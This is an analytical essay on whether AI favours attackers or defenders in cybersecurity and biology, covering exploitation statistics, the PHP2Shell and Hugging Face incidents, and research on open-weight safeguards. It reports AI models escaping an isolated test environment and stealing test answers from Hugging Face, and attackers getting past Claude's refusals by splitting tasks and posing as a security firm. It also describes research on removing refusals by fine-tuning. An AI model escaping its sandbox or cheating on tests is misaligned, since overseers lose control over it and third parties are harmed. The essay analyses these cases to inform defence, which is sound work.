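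*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a direct test of AI attackers against AI defenders, a hacking contest in which both faced the same machines under identical conditions. When a defense counted as successful only if it also kept the services running, attackers' and defenders' results did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This counts against the view that attackers must always win, although it doesn't prove that the sides were equal. The contest also removed many of the disadvantages that real defenders have, such as slow repairs and old equipment.

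### Buterin's defensive technologies

If the balance between attack and defense depends on the technology, people can try to choose technologies that favor defense. Vitalik Buterin proposed this in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen published his "techno-optimist manifesto". Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He calls his approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential (some technologies should advance faster than others).

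His favorite example is Switzerland, which leaves a great deal of power to its cantons and holds referendums on major decisions. He thinks this is possible partly because the country's mountains make it hard to invade. Technology could give other people similar protection. Secure software gives governments less reason to violate everyone's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and quick access to vaccines gives them less reason to restrict people during an epidemic. He also wants sturdier physical infrastructure and tools that help people recognize scams and false claims.

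Andreessen and LeCun expect a general-purpose AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers, whereas Buterin looks for tools that are hard to attack anyone with, such as air filters. Attackers can also use a model that finds software flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may speed up attacks too. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin criticizes people who want to spread AI widely but pay too little attention to defense. He thinks that where attack is easy, they have no answer to the constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent power as the public's protector. Andreessen's plan is open to this criticism because it calls for open source AI with no regulatory barriers but doesn't specify its defense effort.

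Buterin is more hopeful than Amodei about defending against biological attacks. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together make an eighteenfold reduction. If each patient would otherwise infect 12 people, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. With only a sixfold reduction, each patient would still infect two people and the epidemic would keep growing.

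A lot depends on how many buildings get lamps and filters. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install this equipment. That is a good reply to the scenario, but it doesn't help in the years when AI can already advise a poisoner and can't yet install a ventilation system.

He also says that defenses needn't be perfect, because a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to protect. A member of a doomsday cult has no such position, so defenses against a malicious user like this have to stop the attack rather than deter it.

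Buterin found most compelling the objection that superintelligence may arrive before d/acc's defenses do. In *d/acc*, he responds by accepting limits on AI. He would start by making users, companies that offer AI and developers legally liable, and perhaps also the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. Making owners liable would give organizations that are slow to update their software a reason to do so. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He describes both measures as stopgaps, since whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later.

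### The case for wide access

The strongest argument for giving everyone capable AI is that nobody can list every defender. Defenders include the volunteer who maintains little-known software, the clinic's only technician, and the daughter who looks after her father's bank account. A list of approved users may also leave people out for reasons unrelated to security. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large American firms with early access to Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. Customers of the excluded firms presumably need secure software too. A government or company can also withdraw access from people who depend on it.

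Restricting the best AI to institutions also gives them power over ordinary people, who have to trust them to be both competent and well-meaning. Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, because the hunt requires mass surveillance by someone who might turn out to be malicious too. People seem to share this worry. In each of nine small polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly, whichever group held it, though his followers aren't a random sample.

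He would give each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, to warn them about scams and manipulation. He thinks this AI could be "slightly less" intelligent than the one trying to fool them, since it would only have to help them judge what they were seeing. If so, people don't need the most capable model to defend themselves this way.

Spreading AI widely may not keep power balanced, though. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin doubts that many rival AIs would stay equally strong, because one that could improve itself might become far more powerful than the rest. He has seen how much work a balance takes on the Ethereum network, where the share of the most popular program for running the network fell from over 70% to under 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. Zuckerberg hopes for a similar balance among superintelligent agents but says much less about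 who would maintain it.

The argument for wide access is most convincing where people can protect themselves with their own copy of the AI, as with LeCun's personal assistants, and weak for advanced virology. A developer could withhold a few such abilities from the public and still give people nearly all the AI they need to defend themselves.

Someone still has to decide who gets the withheld abilities, but the group given access doesn't have to be small. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts a closed circle of organizations with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI said it was expanding to hundreds of teams and thousands of individual defenders who had verified their identity. Wider access also makes it easier for outsiders to check whether a model is as useful as its developer says. The volunteer with a long public record of repairing software could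 probably get access, but a dissident who needs to secure a banned newspaper's website probably couldn't, because she can't safely tell an American company who she is.

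## What cybersecurity and biology show so far

Andreessen and Zuckerberg both want AI to strengthen defenses in computer security and biology. By December 2026, attackers and defenders had both used AI in computer security long enough to provide evidence about some of Andreessen's and Zuckerberg's promises. Biology has no comparable record of attacks, so the best evidence there comes from experiments.

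### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Finding a software flaw makes nobody safer until someone repairs it. The finder usually reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who check that the flaw is real, write a repair (a patch) and make sure it doesn't break anything else. They then publish the patch, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than it has sped up the later steps.

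*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for the year by November 13, 2026. Another tracker, whose count was slightly lower, had recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that searching with AI drove "a majority of what we're seeing". Large companies can also repair flaws quickly. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company attributed the number to language models.

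Smaller teams are further behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By that count, about 4% had been fixed, although some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. VulnCheck is not neutral, since it sells data that helps companies choose which flaws to fix first, and it thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

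A backlog like this matters for Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation, in which the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If a defender finds 90 of 100 flaws but repairs only four, an attacker who finds 10 can still use nine or ten.

Installing patches takes time as well. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches put the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32, according to the security company Tenable (2026). In 31% of the breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw. Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80.

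Subtracting one median from the other suggests that the typical defender's margin shrank from 88 days to 37. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different datasets and periods. It also doesn't show the worst cases. Attackers exploited 23% of the flaws in Garrity's sample on or before the day of publication, when most owners could not yet have installed a fix.

Still, attackers exploit only a small fraction of the flaws that researchers publish. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those months, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Cornelißen reports that the share was still about 1.4% in November. Attackers had exploited flaws that AI helped to find at about the same rate, 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that, for now, giving defenders better models is more likely to help them strengthen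 software than to help attackers find flaws first.

The low share is only partly reassuring. If it stays at 1.4% while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. Up to June, that number had grown by only 10% over the previous six months, while published flaws grew by 45%. But Garrity points out that attackers often exploit flaws months or years after publication, so it is too early to judge those published in the autumn. A low share also doesn't protect a hospital that runs a program with an exploited flaw.

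Google Threat Intelligence Group found a bigger change. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig reported in *Google* (2026). The monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Google's counts are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two firms must be using different definitions.

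According to Greig, Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a patched program with the older version, which can reveal the flaw that the patch repairs. If so, publishing a patch endangers people who haven't installed it, and an owner who waits 43 days gives attackers that long to exploit the flaw.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 many people feared exactly that. On October 21 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, published patches for two flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws were nicknamed PHP2Shell. Organizations around the world rushed to respond, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

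The longest delay came before anyone thought there was an emergency. Whittaker explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) that researchers had found the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. Ferreira reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem. Earlier in 2026, researchers at a firm called Calif used AI to help build a working attack.

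The maintainers' choice was reasonable at the time, because they had few people and many worse bugs to fix. But whether a bug can be exploited depends on how capable the attackers are. Much old software probably contains bugs that its maintainers judged harmless with human attackers in mind, and better AI makes some of those judgments wrong even though the code hasn't changed.

After Calif reported the attack, the PHP Foundation spent months privately coordinating repairs with the largest web hosts, so that much of the internet would be safe before the flaws became public. Whittaker says the flaws largely stayed secret. But Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on October 17, four days before the patches came out (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026), so either the secret leaked or someone found the flaws independently.

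Everyone else began on October 21. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes server administrators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. An AI with information about the organization's computers could have answered all three questions in minutes, without being a superintelligence. Nine days later, more than 22.6 million installations on the internet were still potentially vulnerable, according to *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026).

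No disaster occurred in the first weeks. SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that by the morning of October 26, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. One researcher had logged 35 successful break-ins on deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of widespread exploitation. Three days later, the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*.

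Whittaker credits the early warnings given to web hosts, and also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations weaken the case as evidence for symmetric defense. The biggest defenders had months of notice, and few attackers had any. The case instead supports giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and as Zuckerberg's plan for early checkpoints would do on a smaller scale.

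The days after October 21 come closer to a fair test, because by then anyone could study the patches with whatever AI they had. Most attackers apparently failed to build anything reliable. But the security firm Trail of Bits said it had a working attack, which it didn't publish, and its chief executive described it as good enough for ordinary servers. So a skilled team could build an attack within days, and the public was protected partly by most criminals' lack of skill, which would be less of an obstacle with better models.

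The case also shows how unevenly defenders are equipped. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation gets more bug reports than before but has about the same number of contributors, while large companies that depend on PHP pay little towards it. Access to a better bug-finding model would give the foundation even more reports. It would benefit more from money, and from an AI that could check reports and write fixes its volunteers could trust.

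### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on a computer that processes data on the site. From there the intruder collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an AI agent, or a swarm of them, and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Fortune (2026) called the incident the first significant autonomous AI hack.

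Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were the intruder. It had been testing how well they could turn software flaws into attacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one program that connected them to the outside and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and stole them from its database.

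AI also helped Hugging Face respond. A language model that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion. Staff first tried to analyze the log with leading hosted models, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually have taken days, and they didn't have to send any stolen passwords outside the company.

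This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders when they most need help. The programmer and blogger Willison wrote that the incident helped make the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure software. Hugging Face drew a more limited lesson. It advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

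An approved-access program might also have worked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program afterwards, but a company that first applies during a break-in may be approved too late. Zuckerberg slightly overstates the role of open models when he says that Hugging Face relied on them to patch vulnerabilities. In its disclosure, the company says that it used GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack, but doesn't say that the model wrote any patches.

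We can learn much less from the incident about malicious users. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to steal from Hugging Face. The company had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual classifiers for the test, and one of the models was a research prototype it never intended to release. A criminal with a subscription would have had to get past the safeguards of a weaker model, so we can't infer that ordinary criminals could do the same.

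The agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public. A malicious user with the same ability might have done more damage by altering those models or selling the credentials. The incident is a warning about what could happen if a model this capable leaked or if downloadable models caught up with it. It also shows that even a company with its own AI-assisted security can take a weekend to stop such an intruder.

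### Criminals and governments that used AI

Cases of deliberate harm provide better evidence. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid ransoms, some of more than $500,000.

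Three months later, Anthropic published the report that LeCun dismissed as a way of frightening regulators. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The group got around Claude's refusals by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a legitimate security firm. Claude made mistakes, and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic found and closed the accounts, but only after some of the attacks had succeeded.

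In a third case, which came out of the PHP emergency, a suspected China-linked attacker used an AI-assisted version of the PHP attack to take full control of 25 servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Greig explains that the PHP flaws only let the attacker run commands on a firewall, a device meant to keep intruders out. The attacker combined them with a separate Linux flaw to get full control. Jones reports in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (2026) that the targets included sites linked to the US government.

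The attacker seems to have been skilled and to have chosen the targets carefully. That fits Google's finding that the rise in exploitation came from targeted attacks on high-risk flaws rather than from a flood of new ones. Careful targeting is also a reason not to treat every compromised server as equally important, since 25 is a tiny fraction of 22.6 million but may be all that a spy wants.

Anthropic could describe two of these attacks in detail because the attackers used a model on its servers. If they had run a downloaded model, no developer would have seen the conversations, and investigators might never have learned how much AI contributed. So the public record probably understates the use of open models in attacks, though nobody knows by how much.

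The evidence from computer security supports a modest form of the defense claim. Defenders are using AI to find flaws on a huge scale, exploitation has grown without becoming a catastrophe, and warning the biggest defenders first seems to have helped a great deal. But the evidence doesn't yet support Zuckerberg's stronger claim that everyone will be safer than today if everyone has the same AI. The main shortage is of people to fix programs and install the fixes, and universal access would solve it only if AI did most of that work and the owners of old systems allowed it.

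### AI and novices in the laboratory

AI began to beat biology experts on written tests in 2025. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on Virology Capabilities Test questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. The model answered about 44% of the questions correctly, and the experts averaged about 22%. More than half of the model's answers were still wrong, and a novice might not be able to tell which ones.

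*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model makes its user more capable. "Dual-use" means that the knowledge can serve medicine or weapons, and "in silico" means on a computer. Novices attempted several sets of biology tasks, some with access to AI models and a comparison group with only the internet. Those with AI did significantly better than the comparison group and outperformed experts, despite the models' safeguards.

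These tasks involved no hands-on laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with such work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial by the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, whom *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes as undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that safely modeled the work involved in making a virus from scratch. The trial randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

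AI made no significant difference to the main result, the share of participants who finished the full set of core tasks. Of the 153 participants, about four in the group with AI finished (5.2%), compared with about five in the group without it (6.6%; p = 0.759).

Numbers this small imply a wide 95% margin, from AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by more than three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The trial is therefore compatible with no uplift, and also with the doubling that Amodei said Anthropic's own measurements suggested. Like the 2024 RAND study, it can rule out a very large effect, but not a smaller one that would still be worrying.

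Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the group with AI did better at 16 of 17 steps. This is a hint that AI helped a little. It would be stronger evidence if the steps were independent, because a result that lopsided would then almost never happen by chance. But the same people carried out all the steps, so a few talented students in one group could have raised its score on most of them.

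Together, the studies suggest that in 2025 AI gave novices much of an expert's knowledge but little of an expert's hands-on skill. That supports LeCun's point about rocket engines, that good instructions are not enough. But the trial tested models from mid-2025. Meta's tests of Muse Spark suggest that newer models may help more, though nobody has published a similar trial with models from late 2026.

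The choice of participants matters too. A beginner has to learn everything, including how to hold the equipment, while someone with a year or two of training may be missing only a few pieces of knowledge that an AI could supply. AI might therefore help a mediocre biologist more than a student, and the mediocre biologist is also more likely to succeed. Scientists have already used AI to engineer new viruses, according to Platformer, though these were no threat to people. That work required experts, but it shows that AI can extend what they do.

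On the other hand, Active Site gave the students a working laboratory and legal supplies, and they didn't have to work in secret. An attacker would have to get a laboratory and supplies alone, hide the work, and complete other steps that the trial didn't include, so the 5% to 7% of students who finished were still far from having a weapon.

These studies measure how much AI helps a would-be attacker. They don't test the defense claim, and nobody has run a trial in which defenders with AI had to contain what attackers with AI had made. If AI helps attackers only a little, people are safe because attackers still can't do much, not because defenders can stop them, and that safety lasts only until attackers get better help.

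### Why a vaccine takes longer than a patch

Like PHP's maintainers, a biological defender has to notice the problem, design a remedy, check that it works and get it to everyone, but almost all of these steps take longer. A company can search a log within minutes of an alert. The first people to catch a new virus may think they have flu, and some may infect others before they feel ill. Nobody knows there is something to defend against until someone notices that the illness is unusual and sends samples to a laboratory.

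AI could help most with design, which may already be the fastest step. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December. Perfect AI design would have saved a few days out of about eleven months.

The company and its partners spent most of the remaining time on trials and manufacturing. A programmer can test a patch on a spare computer in an afternoon and remove it if something goes wrong, but nobody can remove a vaccine from a person. Volunteers need weeks to develop immunity, and researchers then have to wait until enough of them have encountered the virus to show whether the vaccine works. Regulators could accept less evidence in an emergency, as Amodei would like, but healthy people would then receive a vaccine whose risks were less well understood.

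Defenses are also harder to distribute in biology than in cybersecurity. Once a software patch exists, a million copies cost almost nothing. Factories have to make each dose of a vaccine, and distributors often have to keep it cold and get it to someone who can inject it. Many people need two doses. Treatments avoid some of these problems because only the sick need them, but doctors have to reach each patient early enough, and a new drug also needs trials.

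The threat also grows during the delay. If 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every week, there would be about 7,000 cases after 43 days, the median time to patch in Verizon's study. There would be about 38,000 after 60 days, roughly how long Amodei thinks regulators should have taken to approve the Covid vaccines. Security experts find 43 days alarmingly slow for a software patch, but it would be remarkably fast for a vaccine against a new disease.

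Defenses already in place when the virus arrives, such as the clean indoor air that Buterin and Amodei recommend, avoid most of this delay. Better AI could also speed up trial design or the search for existing drugs that work. But so far the evidence from biology gives little support to the idea that equal access to AI favors defenders. It mainly suggests that making a weapon was still hard for a novice with the models of 2025.

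### Explaining why there are few attacks

The predicted disasters haven't happened, as people who favor wide access often point out, but the lack of attacks has at least three possible explanations. Safeguards may have stopped people who would otherwise have succeeded, few people may have wanted to attack, or those who wanted to may have lacked the ability, even with AI.

Lack of motive can't explain much of why so few software flaws are exploited, because many criminals want to make money by breaking into computers. The low share probably reflects how attackers use their time. A gang that can already get into enough companies through old flaws has no reason to study 100,000 new ones. If AI makes each attack easier, the gang may start using flaws that weren't worth the trouble before, so the 1.4% could rise even if defenders do nothing wrong.

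In biology all three explanations are plausible. Zuckerberg suspects that few people want to start an epidemic, and Amodei suspects that most of those who do lack the ability. If the good record is instead due to safeguards, it is a reason to keep them, and removing them could lead to attacks quite soon.

Some evidence could help separate these explanations before any attack succeeds. Developers of hosted models could publish how often their classifiers block serious requests for help with weapons, and how many of the people making them keep trying, which would provide some evidence about motive. Police could report how would-be attackers in failed plots had used AI, and whether a refusal had delayed them. Researchers could repeat Active Site's trial with each new generation of models, and with people who have some training, to see whether lack of ability is still the obstacle.

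## What changes when model weights are released

Safeguards may help to explain why attacks have been rare, but most of them don't survive when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer permanently gives up monitoring, improved filters, control over access and the power to withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute.

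### Recalls and repairs

In June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The result was clumsy, but it showed that a developer can recall a hosted model. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order wouldn't have affected the copies people already had.

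The ability to repair a model matters more often than the ability to recall it. If someone discovers a trick that gets a hosted model to help with a dangerous bacterium, the developer can retrain its classifier so that the trick stops working for everyone, and may be able to search the logs for people who used it. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to download it. Zuckerberg's comparison with open source software fails here because the owner of a vulnerable web server wants the patch, while a malicious user has reason to keep the old model.

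Refusals are also fairly easy to train away, and most malicious users wouldn't have to do this themselves, since other people have already posted "uncensored" versions of many open models. AISI's testers hardly needed an uncensored version of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model. It occasionally refused one of their hacking tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

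Developers of open models have often reported how frequently the released version refuses harmful requests, which is weak evidence of how an altered version would behave. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested the model as an attacker would, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed a skilled adversary who could spend over a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

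They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles from competitions.

The biology version of gpt-oss improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It was compared with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was about level with o3 on tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. It still couldn't match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking, and no model completed any simulated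 network attack without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level even after this treatment, and the company released it. Testing a model this way is much better than counting refusals. But Wallace and colleagues admit that they used fairly small sets of training examples and simple tools, and didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's training data. Attackers will also develop better methods. OpenAI can retest a hosted model against those methods and restrict it if it fails, but its judgment of gpt-oss has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

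The other reason for releasing gpt-oss was that it added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of small steps can still reach a dangerous level. If each of ten releases is 3% more capable than the best open model before it, the last is 34% more capable than the best open model before the first, yet every developer can truthfully say that its release added little. The marginal-risk argument from Andreessen's firm and Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold both have this weakness. A fixed limit on the capabilities of open models would avoid it.

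### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They listed terms that tend to appear in writing relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a gentler version, a small classifier let harmless documents back in during the final stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

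The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the harder of two tests of biology relevant to weapons, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text. Attackers could undo earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training much better than those safeguards did, through all 10,000 steps.

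O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run it can probably run it for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, since their dataset and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost would probably stop a lone amateur, but not a government or a wealthy cult.

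A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers included the abstract of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, prevented this. But no defense they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. They point out that someone who can find the paper can read it without an AI. That is less reassuring about an agent that can read 500 papers and work out which results fit together than about a model given a single abstract.

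OpenAI had tried something similar with gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets, and saw no substantial effect on the model's knowledge of biology. The two results are probably compatible, because a model can still learn a fact if half the documents containing it are removed, but not if all of them are.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking would probably be hard to filter out too, because finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing programs. The Chinese company Z.ai writes on its page for *GLM-5.3*, an open model from August 2026, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. So filtering may help most in biology, where other defenses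 are weakest.

### Follow-up research in 2026

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering training data one of the most durable defenses currently available, but adds that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are large.

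In October, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raised a more serious challenge. It reports that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found can be reproduced with few resources in their unfiltered model, which still has the dangerous knowledge. The method changes the model's parameterization, meaning how its numbers encode what it does.

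A toy model with one number shows how this is possible. Suppose the model stores a number w and outputs it. An equivalent model stores v = 100w and outputs v/100, so the two always give the same answer. In ordinary training, each step changes a stored number in proportion to that number's effect on the answer. Changing v has a hundredth of the effect of changing w, so each step moves v a hundredth as far, and each unit it moves changes the answer a hundredth as much. The second model therefore learns 10,000 times more slowly, although it is exactly as capable as the first. An attacker who noticed this could compensate by taking bigger steps.

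Slow retraining, even over 10,000 steps, is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance once parameterization is taken into account. Filtering could still be worthwhile, because a filtered model gives less help to users who don't retrain it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and regularly interrupted the training to push the model away from the unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. With a billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The October objection may apply to this result too, because it also measures how much retraining an attack takes. Stronger suppression also makes the model somewhat worse at the material it is supposed to keep.

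### How long the delay lasts

Since open models can't yet reliably keep their safeguards, defenders depend on these models being weaker than the best hosted ones. AISI and the research group Epoch AI have both measured how far open models lag, and Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | When | Ability | How far the best open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
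| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates show no clear trend, and the true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of test questions, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers of open models train more on material that resembles the public tests. However, AISI's tests may overstate the gap, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, as a determined attacker would.

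An open model's low price can also make up for its weaker capabilities. One run of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5.

AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best hosted models. Four months is almost three times the 43 days the typical organization takes to install a patch, so the delay is useful in computer security if a patch exists. The backlog in Anthropic's ledger shows that often none does. In biology, even seven months is less than Moderna needed to get its Covid vaccine authorized, and far less than it would take to put air filters in most buildings.

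The delay for any particular ability ends when someone publishes a model that has it. Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so if open models trail by six or seven months, one with similar hacking skills would be due in October or November. AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump that open developers may take longer to match. Still, hospitals shouldn't count on having much more time than that.

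A lead of several months in AI no longer protects users from some attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in Firefox's code, so an attacker with a downloaded model could study them while users waited. Those users need the update within days or hours.

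### If foreign models are open anyway

A company's decision to withhold its model's weights can look pointless if a foreign rival releases an equally good model. The strongest open models have come from Chinese companies since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would lead the rest of the world to adopt Chinese models.

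This is a good argument for publishing a model that is no more dangerous than the ones people can already download, but it doesn't apply to the best models. If a leading American company published its best model tomorrow, the delay of several months would vanish for everything that model can do. The delay exists because the leading companies hold their models back, and any one of them can end it. If three leading companies each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all three would is about 73%.

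The argument also assumes that China will keep allowing open release. Beijing has strong reasons to do so. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that open weights help offset China's shortage of computing power. But they see the government moving towards a system in which companies could freely publish basic models, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access, possibly by barring public release.

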